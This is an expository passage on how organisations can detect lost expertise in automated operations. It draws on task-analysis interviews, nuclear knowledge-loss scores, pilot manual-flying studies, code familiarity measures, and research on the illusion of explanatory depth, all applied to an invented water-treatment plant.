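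Sometimes an expert's knowledge is of a pattern. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) studied newborn intensive care nurses who watch for necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. Each early sign is likely to appear at some point in a baby's stay even without the disease. Experienced nurses track small changes over time and notice when several occur together, a skill the teaching literature did little to help new nurses learn. Listing this knowledge as "watch for early signs" would omit most of what the experienced nurses know.

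An ordinary task analysis records the actions in a job and their order. Cognitive task analysis looks for the judgements behind them. Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997), in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, developed a short version for course designers who have little time, built around three interviews:

1. The expert divides the task into three to six steps and points out which ones take thought.
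2. The interviewer asks about particular kinds of expertise, such as spotting an anomaly or working around faulty equipment. For each, the expert gives a real example, the cues that helped and the reason a beginner would struggle.
3. The expert works through a difficult scenario, which can be on paper. At each decision, the interviewer asks what is going on, what the expert would do and why, how else one could read the situation, and what mistake an inexperienced person would make.

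In one example from fire command, an explosion has damaged a row of offices. An experienced commander searches the offices where people are most likely to be, while a novice would follow the training and start at the source of the explosion. The interviewer collects difficult judgements like this from several experts and puts them in a table, with why each is difficult, the common errors and the useful cues. Much of the table can go straight into the knowledge list, and the common errors are useful for writing test questions.

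Interviews about past incidents bring out knowledge that people do not think to mention when asked about their job in general. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* describes a technique that he and two colleagues developed in 1988 with fire commanders, in which the interviewer questions an expert about an unusual real event. In Hoffman's shorter version, the expert recounts the most recent problem, the interviewer draws up a timeline, and the expert corrects it. They then go through the timeline again, and at each point the interviewer asks what information the expert used, where it came from and how the case compared with typical ones. Another of Hoffman's questions, which suits automated plants especially well, is about times when the equipment or the data pointed one way and the expert's judgement pointed another.

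At the invented plant, a veteran might recall that during the last bad storm she held a sample up to the light, saw the clumps were much smaller than usual, and stopped trusting the controller. The examiner can then ask the other operators about that cue. Medical educators already turn such interviews into exercises. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) drew on interviews to write realistic simulations for teaching nursing students to recognise sepsis, and separately sought agreement among sepsis specialists on what the course should contain.

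It is less clear that a structured interview works better than a sensible conversation. Militello and colleagues tested their interview method with 23 graduate students who knew nothing about the jobs they were studying, fire command and naval electronic warfare. Eleven learned the method in a six-hour workshop, and the other twelve questioned experts in their own way. About 93% of the items the trained students collected concerned thinking rather than plain facts or actions, and experts judged that, on average, at least 90% of the information was the kind only experienced people would know. But the researchers found few differences between the two groups, though both were small and varied a lot internally.

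The results also show why someone who knows the process has to check the list. Experts rated 92% of the trained students' learning objectives for fire command as accurate, but only 54% of those for electronic warfare, where the students struggled with the technical terms. The students also did not generally come up with the same items, unsurprisingly, since each had access to only two interviews. Militello and colleagues normally recommend interviewing three to five experts. At a plant, these should come from different shifts and include people who worked there before the automation.

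### The nuclear industry's scores

Nuclear operators have a widely used method for deciding whose knowledge to save first. The Tennessee Valley Authority's *Knowledge Retention* describes the method that this large US public power company began developing in 1999, when it expected 30–40% of its workforce to retire within five years. The company asked employees when they planned to leave and asked their managers how critical each position was. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2017 guidance, *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, uses nearly the same scheme, rating each employee from 1 to 5 on two factors.

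| Score | Attrition factor: expected departure | Position factor: knowledge and difficulty of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented; 3–5 years of training and experience; no ready replacement |
| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical, with some documentation or limited duplication elsewhere; 2–4 years |
| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Important, but documents exist or colleagues share it; 1–2 years |
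| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Procedural, with clear and current procedures; under a year |
| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common; recruits need little extra training |

The total risk is the product of the two factors. A score of 20–25 requires immediate action, including a plan to retain the person's knowledge. At 16–19, managers plan how and when to replace the person, and at 10–15 they look further ahead. Below 10, they note what the position does and whether it will need filling. Because both factors are whole numbers, the only possible score in the 16–19 band is 16.

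For a high-scoring employee, the company's interviewers ask what colleagues will miss most, how to do particular tasks, what facts and contacts the person relies on, and what tends to go wrong. They then pick out the few items worth acting on. One foreman could judge corrosion inside a pipe by tapping it with a certain wrench and listening, so the company had him coach others and filmed him doing it. If only one person can repair an old machine, the best solution is sometimes to replace the machine.

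Managers can easily misjudge the position factor. The IAEA warns that managers tend to rate their best performers as having unique knowledge, and advises the management team to review the ratings together. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, managers feared losing a systems engineer until they found that two or three colleagues knew each of his systems nearly as well.

The attrition factor can be wrong too. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Succession Planning* (2006) found that 64% of the employees who retired in fiscal year 2005 left before their reported or projected date. Someone with unique knowledge who expects to leave in the fourth calendar year scores 3 × 5 = 15, but if she leaves next year, she should have scored 25. The review also found that a high score did not guarantee action. Of 41 high-priority positions, 18 were outside the nuclear division, and human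 resources had no information on efforts to retain the knowledge in any of those 18.

The bigger problem for detecting silent loss is that both factors describe what happens when someone leaves. Suppose an operator at the invented plant was once the best at dosing by hand, last did it in 2019 and plans to stay for another twenty years. Even with the highest position factor, she scores 1 × 5 = 5, which is in the lowest band, and she will score the same next year even if she has forgotten everything by then. The accountants who forgot how to do fixed-asset work would also have scored low if they had no plans to leave.

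The IAEA advises a retention plan for anyone with a position factor of 5, in case they leave unexpectedly. It also recommends a table that marks which employee has which competence. But managers fill in the table from what they know about their staff, and a mark can remain long after the employee has lost the skill. The guidance is explicitly about employees leaving, so this is more a limit of scope than a mistake, but it is still a good reason for plants to record when each person last used or demonstrated the knowledge. The scheme remains in use, and the *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) of Eskom, the South African electricity company, includes a risk matrix with the same two factors.

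### Bloomfield's proposal

Even a good list can become a document that people sign without thinking. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, argues that this is happening to safety cases, the arguments and evidence a company uses to show that a system is safe enough to operate. A safety case is supposed to demonstrate that the people responsible understand the risks. But organisations outsource work, lose experienced staff and face pressure to move faster, and they can end up concentrating on producing the document. AI tools could make this worse by generating coherent cases that nobody has understood. Reviewers may not notice, because people often believe they understand a mechanism until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

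Bloomfield proposes two linked documents. An Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is good enough for one decision. It covers the evidence, the assumptions, the deliberate simplifications in the models, the reasons for doubt, and the possibility of something so new that existing explanations no longer work. It also includes deliberate pauses and prompts that make reviewers question the reasoning. In a Personal Understanding Statement, one person explains what they understand and why it is enough for their role. The statement covers how the system behaves, the reasoning and evidence on both sides, and the remaining doubts. Colleagues can challenge what the person writes.

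The invented plant could write an Understanding Basis for its decision to run the night shift with two operators. The plant would have to explain why this is acceptable when, on 48% of nights, neither understands the acid problem. In a personal statement, a shift leader might write that she knows why extra coagulant can backfire, has seen it happen once, and isn't sure how quickly lime works in cold water. Her uncertainty about lime is probably the most useful part, because the examiner can ask about it next.

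Bloomfield calls the proposal preliminary and says that trials are a next step, so there is no evidence yet that writing these documents improves anyone's understanding or exposes a lack of it. A personal statement is also partly a self-assessment, and most programmers in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues failed to notice any difference in how well they knew their two pieces of code. Bloomfield suggests some checks that do not rely on self-assessment, such as showing reviewers plausible but flawed output, or asking them to defend the argument without the automated help.

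### Two ways to get the list wrong

The easier mistake is to list procedures without the reasons for them. Some of the Navy instructors whom Militello and colleagues consulted feared that any attempt to document expertise would produce such a list. At the invented plant, the entry might read "In a storm, if the water stays cloudy, reduce the dose and add lime." An operator could recite this and still do harm, because in most storms cloudy water needs more coagulant. A better entry would ask the operator to explain why an extra dose can backfire and how to tell whether the water needs more coagulant or less. The procedure still belongs in the manual, where an operator can look it up once he knows which problem he has.

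The other mistake is to list only failures that have already happened. Incident interviews encourage this because they cover only incidents that people remember, and operators who handle two disturbances a year have few to recall. The accounting firm's most expensive gap would not have appeared in an incident log, because for years the software had correctly made the entries that were later missing. To find such gaps, someone can go through the automation's functions one by one and ask what operators would see if each stopped, or if a sensor kept showing a normal value after it had failed.

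This search will also miss some failures. Bloomfield, drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, warns that when something unprecedented happens, people's first impulse is to fit it into categories they already have. An occasional unlisted fault is therefore worth including, to see whether operators recognise that none of the usual explanations fits.

### The invented plant's list

After the interviews and the search through the software, the plant's managers settle on five items. The third column again assumes night shifts of two operators chosen at random.

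| Knowledge item | Who holds it now | Nights when neither operator knows | Priority | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why more coagulant can make storm water cloudier, and how to tell when it will | 6 operators | 48% | High | Give all the readings and ask what another dose would do, and why |
| How to recognise a cloudiness sensor that has stuck at a normal value | Unknown | Unknown | High | Freeze the reading during a simulator run, without warning |
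| How to choose a dose from a jar test | 4 operators | 63% | Medium | Have the operator set a dose with the controller off |
| Why the software never washes two filters at once | The control engineer, who works days | 100% | Medium, rising to high when she retires next spring | Ask what would happen if an operator washed two together |
| Why the first water through the filters after a restart must go to waste | 15 operators | 5% | Low | Ask for an explanation before the next planned restart |

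The first two items have high priority because operators may not realise that anything is wrong, and so would not call for help. But when the controller fails, an alarm sounds, and the shift can close the intake and phone someone who knows how to do a jar test or when to wash the filters. A restart can usually wait until a colleague arrives, and most operators know that item anyway.

Nobody at the plant has encountered a stuck cloudiness sensor, so the managers do not know who could recognise one. They give this knowledge high priority until they have tested some operators. The filter item came from asking what the software does without alerting anyone. The engineer who knows the answer would score 25 on the nuclear scale if her manager rated her knowledge as unique, so both methods indicate that someone needs to learn from her before the spring.

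The list also needs an owner who is told about changes to the plant. If the plant switches to a less acidic coagulant, the owner needs to update the model answer for the first item the same day, or the examiner will mark down operators who have kept up with the change.

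## Reading work records for signs of loss

Testing all 20 operators at the invented water-treatment plant on all five items of its knowledge list would take 100 tests. The plant already keeps shift logs, alarm histories and software change records, which its managers can use to decide whom to test first. Reading them takes little effort and takes nobody off shift. But the records mostly cover what operators did, so the managers have to infer what the operators know.

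### Exposure records

An exposure record logs how often and how recently a person has done a task by hand. It might include hours of manual operation, the date of the last practice and the number of different faults the person has diagnosed. At the invented plant, different people stand out depending on which of these figures is used.

| Operator | Hours of dosing by hand, past year | Last dosed by hand | Different faults diagnosed in three years, including drills |
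|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Last month | 1 |
| B | 6 | Last spring | 5 |
| C | 0 | 2019 | 0 |
| D | 0 | Never | 0 |

Operator A has the most hours because he switches the controller off on quiet mornings, when the river is clear and almost any sensible dose works. B has far fewer hours, but she spent them in a storm and has worked through several different faults, so she is more likely to recognise the acid problem. C and D both have zeros for hours and faults and differ only in the date column, but C may have forgotten the chemistry, while D never had to learn it.

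The count of faults has to include drills because real cases are rare. The plant's 20 operators handle six disturbances in three years, with one operator handling each, so at least 14 of them will have had no real case.

### How well recent practice predicts flying

The best evidence on whether exposure records predict performance comes from airline pilots. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) studied 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fare airline. Each flew a simulated approach without autopilot, in a crosswind and with one engine shut down, and had to climb away at the last moment because cloud hid the runway. Afterwards the pilots reported how many approaches they had flown largely by hand in the past month. Their answers ranged from none to ten and averaged three.

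Among 46 pilots, those who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their airspeed more steadily. The correlation between the number of these approaches and variation in airspeed was −0.44, adjusted for total flying hours. Total hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. Career hours on less automated aircraft correlated with how pilots moved the controls, but not with how closely the aircraft kept to its intended path or speed.

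A correlation of −0.44 means that recent practice accounts for about 19% of the variation in airspeed control. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 64% of the pilots with less practice than the median would also be in the worse half for airspeed control. A manager who used the record to pick out the weaker half would therefore be wrong about more than one pilot in three, compared with one in two by chance. The true link may be stronger, because all the pilots had just passed their annual simulator check, which narrowed the differences between them.

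Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than career experience. Across 74 measures, he found 12 significant correlations for recent practice and six for career hours on less automated aircraft. But the probabilities printed in the thesis imply that he used a one-sided test for recent practice and a stricter two-sided test for career hours. Under the two-sided test, only five of the 12 remain significant, which makes the comparison much closer. The airspeed result is one of the five, so there is still good reason to record recent practice. Pilots also have some choice about when to switch the autopilot off, and those who fly well by hand may do so more often.

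In a larger study, Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), rosters accounted for most of the difference in how much practice pilots got. A European airline chose 126 of its pilots at random, so keen pilots could not volunteer. The 126 pilots flew a simulated approach to Munich in which both the autopilot and the flight director, the display that shows a pilot which way to steer, failed. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar analysed the same flights further in *Stirring the Pot* (2018), which describes the four groups of pilots.

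| Group | Average age | Average career hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul predicted accuracy better than any other factor the researchers examined, including total experience and time since flight school. In the most demanding part of the approach, long-haul pilots strayed sideways by an average of 0.24 to 0.28 dots on the instrument's scale, depending on their style of flying, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for short-haul pilots. The licensing limit is one dot. Comparing these groups helps separate practice from age, because the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers and had left flight school about six years earlier.

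In the 2018 paper, the type of flying (short-haul or long-haul) accounted for about 28% of the variation in pilots' side-to-side control stick inputs once other factors were set aside, and rank for about 4%. However, the short-haul pilots all flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots all flew the much heavier A340. Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of practice on these inputs from the effect of the aircraft.

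An earlier paper from the same group, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), suggests what would happen if an airline used such a record to find weak pilots. It compared the two extremes, 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers, some of whom may also be in the larger study. The groups differed greatly in overall accuracy, with an effect size *r* of about 0.73 sideways and 0.74 vertically, where 1 would mean that group membership explained all the variation. Comparing extremes tends to exaggerate an effect, and the first officers had also practised manual flying in their latest simulator sessions, while the captains had mostly practised making decisions.

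Seven of the captains and two of the first officers went outside the licensing limits. An airline that flagged every long-haul captain would catch seven of these nine pilots, but would also flag 20 captains who flew acceptably. Flagging would be a reasonable way to choose whom to give a short test, but a terrible basis for grounding pilots.

All these results concern skill at the controls, which may fade at a different rate from understanding. Werfelman (2015) reports on a study in which Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots. Manual control stayed strong even among pilots who said they rarely practised it, but the thinking that goes with manual flight suffered, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner and colleagues' *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* draws on earlier research to argue that cognitive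 skills need more frequent practice than hand-eye skills, however well people first learned them. Hours at the controls could therefore be a poor guide to understanding. At the invented plant, the number of faults an operator has diagnosed is probably a better guide than the hours spent dosing by hand.

The record should also note how much help a person had. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres using only raw instrument readings. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a scale where the certification standard was 4, although 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They may have overestimated how often they did so. But flying by hand while the flight director shows where to steer is also very different practice from working out the steering oneself, and a log that counts only "manual flying" would not distinguish between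 them.

### The 2016 audit of US airlines

Sometimes nobody keeps an exposure record. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, concluded that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

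The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random, and only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. None of the nine specified in its initial simulator programme how long pilots had to practise manual flying. In 2013 the FAA had encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand, but it had not checked whether they had done so. Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, which its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in.

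A pilot who passed a check had not necessarily shown manual flying skill. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes. An airline that recorded only the date and the pass would not know how much the pilot had relied on the autopilot.

The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training to maintain and demonstrate their manual skills. The agency agreed and said that its 2013 training rule addressed the problem. The rule gave airlines until 2019 to add manual simulator exercises, including hand-flown arrivals and departures. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra exercises would be enough.

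The rule changed what pilots had to practise in simulators but did not provide a count of manual flying on real flights. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites the current US minimum for airline pilots as three take-offs and landings in the preceding 90 days. A pilot can meet that requirement while the autopilot flies nearly everything in between.

### What flight data can add

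In flight-data monitoring, airlines routinely analyse data from their aircraft's recorders, such as speed, position and control movements. If the data include the state of the autopilot, an airline can calculate exactly how much a pilot flew without it in the past month, instead of relying on the pilot's memory.

It is harder to judge from these data how well the pilot flew. Monitoring software usually flags events, such as an aircraft exceeding a speed limit. Ebbatson considered events too coarse for his research, and they are also too coarse to detect gradual decline. If a pilot's control of airspeed gets a little rougher every year, the software flags nothing until the aircraft exceeds the limit.

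Ebbatson therefore tried finer measures. He combined four, covering how steadily the pilot followed the runway's guidance beam and held airspeed, and how much the pilot worked the control wheel and rudder. The resulting formula agreed with an examiner's rating of "tolerable" or "desirable" for about 90% of pilots, but the examiners rated 78% as desirable, so calling every pilot desirable would have agreed with them 78% of the time. The formula correctly identified only 75% of the tolerable pilots, and Ebbatson had too few pilots to test it on a fresh group. He left open whether it would work on data from real flights.

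Control movements are still worth recording because they can show effort that isn't visible in the flight path. In Ebbatson's study, pilots with more recent practice tended to make smaller control inputs. Similarly, Bainbridge described experienced process operators who moved a plant to a new level with few actions. The invented plant could log how many times an operator corrects the dose before the water settles, as well as whether the water stays within limits.

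Flight recorders have limitations that more precise measurements cannot fix. While the autopilot is flying, a smooth flight path reflects the autopilot's performance rather than the pilot's. Pilots who choose when to fly by hand will probably choose good weather and a quiet airport, so even years of excellent data may not show how they would cope with a failure at night. The data also do not show why a pilot made a mistake. If the airspeed drops, the pilot may not have known what to do, or may have been too busy to look.

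### Who knows the code

A software team's version history records every change to the code and who made it. Teams can use this record to calculate the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of the code without anyone who knows it. The name comes from imagining that those people are hit by a truck.

Suppose four programmers maintain the hypothetical plant's control software, which has ten modules of equal size. The team counts a programmer as knowing a module if its history shows substantial work by that person.

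| Programmer | Modules credited |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Ben | 1, 2, 3, 7 |
| Chloe | 4, 5, 8 |
| Dev | 9, 10 |

If Ana leaves, only module 6 has nobody left who knows it. If Ben leaves too, five modules are uncovered, which is exactly half. Losing any other pair would leave no more than five uncovered, but losing Ana, Ben and Chloe would leave eight, so the truck factor is three. That seems fairly safe for a team of four.

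But the calculation assumes that people remember whatever they once wrote. Models of code familiarity try to correct this. A typical model gives programmers credit for creating a file and for each later change, and reduces the credit when colleagues change the file. Some models also reduce it as time passes. A simple version is

familiarity = *s* × 0.5^(*t*/*h*),

where *s* is the share of the code that has stayed the same since the programmer last worked on it, *t* is the time since then, and *h* is the time in which memory of unchanged code falls by half. Ben last worked on modules 1 to 3 three years ago, and colleagues have since rewritten 40% of them. If *h* is one year, his familiarity is 0.6 × 0.125, or about 0.08. The team sets a cut-off of 0.25, so Ben no longer counts as knowing these modules. Losing Ana and Chloe would now leave seven modules uncovered, and the truck factor falls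 to two.

The one-year half-life is an assumption, and a team should check it by asking people to explain modules they last touched at different times. A single half-life is also crude, because Ben may have forgotten the individual lines but still remember why the software never washes two filters at once. Knowing that reason is closer to what Naur meant by the theory of a program.

AI-written code causes a worse problem, because the person whose name is on a change may never have understood it. In LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026), Storey describes a student who had generated code with AI and could not make a requested change because each attempt broke something else. The version history would presumably have listed this student as the author. If Chloe had AI write her parts of modules 4 and 5 and accepted them once the tests passed, Ana is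 the only person who knows those modules. Her departure alone would then leave six of the ten modules uncovered, so the real truck factor is one.

Giving credit for reviews does not solve this, because a programmer who approves a colleague's change without reading it gets the same entry in the history as one who spent an hour on it. The history can also understate what someone knows. An engineer who has spent years diagnosing faults in a module may know it thoroughly without ever having changed a line.

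Records of AI use don't reveal much about understanding. LeadDev reports on two interns at the software company Infobip who both used AI daily and turned to it first when stuck. One asked follow-up questions and could explain the code fully, while the other accepted the code with little review. Over the internship, the first intern's skills grew by three points and the second's by none. A log of how often they used AI would have looked the same for both, though two interns are too few to prove much.

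Infobip also surveyed 96 former interns. Those from before AI tools became common reported that their technical skill had grown by 2.50 points on average, compared with 1.56 for later groups, while interns' satisfaction with the programme was rising and mentors' scores were stable. The survey asked about current skill, so the earlier interns had had more years to improve, which weakens the comparison. The results are still a good reason not to treat satisfaction scores as evidence of learning.

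### Signs in daily operations

Everyday work can also hint that people no longer understand a system. In software, Storey's *Cognitive debt* mentions heavier review work, harder debugging and slower training of new staff. Control rooms keep similar records, but every sign in them can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How lost understanding could cause it | Innocent explanation | What to check |
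|---|---|---|---|
| Faults take longer to diagnose | Operators no longer know where to look | The automation now handles the easy faults | Times for similar faults only |
| More calls to the vendor | Operators cannot solve problems they used to solve | The equipment is new, or the contract requires a call | Whether the caller already had a diagnosis |
| Restarts with no recorded cause | A restart clears the symptom and nobody knows why | The manual prescribes a restart to restore service quickly | Whether anyone looked for the cause later |
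| Alarms acknowledged without action | Operators do not know what the alarm means | It is a known false alarm, or waiting is correct | Whether the operator can say why waiting was safe |
| Changes approved very quickly | The reviewer did not read them | The change is trivial, or the reviewer helped to write it | The size of the change and the reviewer's earlier involvement |

Average diagnosis time is especially misleading after an upgrade. Suppose operators at another invented plant handle ten faults a year: eight easy ones that take 20 minutes each and two hard ones that take two hours each. The average is 40 minutes. If new software takes over the easy faults, the average triples to two hours, even though the operators are as good as before.

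Some reviews are too short for the reviewer to have read the change. Approving 600 lines in four minutes, for example, means reading two and a half lines a second. But four minutes may be enough if the reviewer sat with the author while the change was being written. A long review doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful, because they may have opened the change and then left their desk.

Fewer calls to the vendor can also be a bad sign. Operators call when they notice something they cannot explain, so those who understand too little to notice will not call. At the accounting firm, queries from the tax office almost stopped while the accountants were losing their knowledge.

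The evidence for Storey's signs is mostly testimony, so it is weaker than the evidence for recent practice as a sign in pilots. A plant or software team has no good basis for setting a numerical threshold until it compares such signs with its own test results.

### When a record should lead to a test

Gan and Gan discuss logging which checking tasks people still perform after automation. They write that such records would describe opportunities for learning but would not measure the resulting capability. An operator who has lost the opportunity to practise may still remember everything, and a full record may consist of the same easy case repeated 40 times. A worrying record should therefore lead to a test of the particular knowledge in doubt before anyone orders retraining or takes an operator off shift.

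At the invented plant, the managers decide to test an operator on a high-priority item after a year without a real case or a drill. Nobody knows how quickly knowledge of the acid problem fades, so the year is a starting guess that they will adjust as results come in. They also check the shift rota, because if operators C and D are due to work the same nights, at least one of them needs a test before the next storm, even if both would normally be tested later in the year.

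Some events call for an immediate test. A change of coagulant makes everybody's earlier practice partly out of date, and if the veteran whom everyone phones is about to retire, managers need to find out what the others can do without her. An operational sign should lead to a test once managers have ruled out the innocent explanation. For example, if storms of similar severity take twice as long to diagnose as they did three years ago, the reason cannot be an upgrade that removed the easy cases.

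The managers also test a few randomly chosen operators with good records. Otherwise they would never find out that Operator A's 40 quiet hours taught him nothing about storms, or whether their records predict anything.

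## Asking operators to explain and predict

Once the managers of the invented plant have decided whom to test first, the quickest check is to ask those operators to rate how well they understand the process. Operator C, who last dosed by hand in 2019, might answer "six out of seven". The managers would learn very little from that rating, because people are poor judges of how well they could explain a mechanism. Asking C to explain or predict something takes a few minutes longer, but an examiner can mark the answer.

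### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil ran a series of experiments on how well people judge their own understanding. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. The experimenters taught participants to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener.
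3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, in which each step had to cause the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) describes experiments in which participants re-rated their original knowledge after explaining, after answering a question and after reading an expert's account. The ratings fell, and many people were surprised by how little they knew. Keil (2010) reports in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that someone explaining a lock or a flush toilet may name only one or two correct components. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of 0.49 standard deviations, calculated from two of the experiments. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of people's initial ratings would be above the average later rating.

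People often overestimate how well they understand the way something works, and they lower their rating after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. They found little or no fall in ratings when people judged their knowledge of facts, procedures or film plots. An operator who says he knows the restart procedure is therefore more likely to be right than one who says he understands why the first water through the filters must go to waste.

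One reason may be that "How does this work?" has two meanings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Ylikoski passes on four more suggestions from Keil's work, all of which fit a control room:

- People can see the mechanism in front of them and mistake what is on display for what is in their heads.
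- Grasping what a part is for feels like grasping how it works inside.
- An explanation has no obvious end, so people cannot easily tell whether theirs is complete.
- People rarely have to explain anything, so they have few past failures to learn from.

Expertise does not remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor describe research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. Easy access to help can strengthen the illusion. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes experiments in which people claimed to understand made-up phenomena better when told that scientists understood them and that the information was easy to get. An operator with a good manual and an engineer on the phone is in a similar position. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* plausibly suggests that easy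 access to AI could enlarge the illusion, but does not measure the effect.

### What the replications add

Other researchers have found the fall in ratings for government policies, historical events and mental disorders. Mills and Keil (2004) extended the work to children in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*. It is less clear why the ratings fall. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) ran three preregistered experiments, two with a control group that explained nothing. In the first of these two, 327 people rated their understanding of six devices. Some then explained one device while the rest copied out a description of a bedroom, and everyone rated all six again.

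| | First rating | Second rating | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device they had explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| The five devices they had not explained | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| All six devices, after copying the description | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |

About half of the fall in confidence happened even when people explained nothing, and people who had struggled to explain a zip also became less confident that they understood helicopters. Wilson also found that confidence fell for devices people had not explained, and that part of the fall lasted for a week.

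There are two other possible reasons for the fall. Wilson mentions regression to the mean. People who happen to rate themselves unusually high will tend to give a more ordinary rating the next time. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, object that the first rating question is ambiguous, so people may read it differently after writing an explanation. Meyers and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling people from the start that understanding meant being able to give the whole causal chain, but the ratings still fell.

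The first rating was a bad guide to what the person could explain, whether it was an illusion, a careless guess or an answer to a different question, so a plant does not need to settle this dispute. The second rating is lower, but it is still only the person's opinion. If Operator C tries to explain the acid problem and then lowers the rating from six to four, the examiner should ignore both numbers and mark the explanation.

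### Confidence and skill among AI users

Recent research on people who work with AI measures confidence and skill separately. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026), a study of AI in education, tested participants without assistance and asked them to judge whether each of their answers was correct. Skill was the number of correct answers. The judgements gave two more scores: how many of them were accurate, and the number of answers participants believed correct minus the number that were. The second score shows overconfidence or underconfidence, but it can mislead on its own. If an operator answers six questions, gets only the first three right, and believes that only the last three are right, the score is zero, which looks like perfect self-knowledge even though all six judgements were wrong.

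*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people predicted their score on a final test of six items. On average they did better than they had predicted, by 0.93 items in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that had used an AI assistant with no extra feedback. Participants also rated their confidence in their answers. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, choosing the one they were more confident in would identify the right answer about 75% of the time in the group without AI and 70% in the group with it, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither measure differed significantly between groups. Confidence therefore gave some indication of which answers were right, but far too little to replace marking them.

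Other studies have found overconfidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people scored about 3 points higher with AI help but overestimated their performance by about 4. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, report a much larger gap among students and academic staff. On the hardest of four maths problems, the share who believed their solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who got it right. But each wave had only 21 to 36 participants, and only those who had used ChatGPT rated their confidence, so the two percentages may describe different people. Participants in both studies could use AI on the task, so the results show how well they judged their work with AI, not what they could do without it.

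A manager cannot correct self-ratings by subtracting a point from everyone's score, because people underestimate themselves on some tests and overestimate themselves on others. People also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use AI on 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. On the easy versions, they expected 20% and the actual rate was 38%.

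### Four kinds of question

Ylikoski argues that understanding is an ability rather than a feeling, and that people who understand something can work out what would happen if things were different. The examiner at the invented plant can turn items from the knowledge list into four kinds of question that require such reasoning.

| Question type | Sample item | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a mechanism | The controller has raised the dose three times in a storm and the water is getting cloudier. Explain step by step how another increase could make it worse. | One point for each correct link, up to five. A pass needs four, including the link from dose to acidity. |
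| Predict the effect of a change | Someone raises the dose by 10%. Will the water at the outlet become clearer, become cloudier or stay the same? Answer for two sets of readings. | One point if both predictions are right, otherwise none. Record the reasons separately. |
| Separate two faults | The river has turned brown, but the cloudiness reading has stayed normal for three hours. Is the treatment coping, or has the sensor stuck? What would you check? | One point for a check that would come out differently in the two cases, and one for saying what each result would mean. |
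| Draw the dependencies | Draw arrows between silt, dose, lime, acidity, clumping and cloudiness. Mark each one plus or minus. | The number of arrows that match the expert's, divided by the number of different arrows in the two drawings together. |

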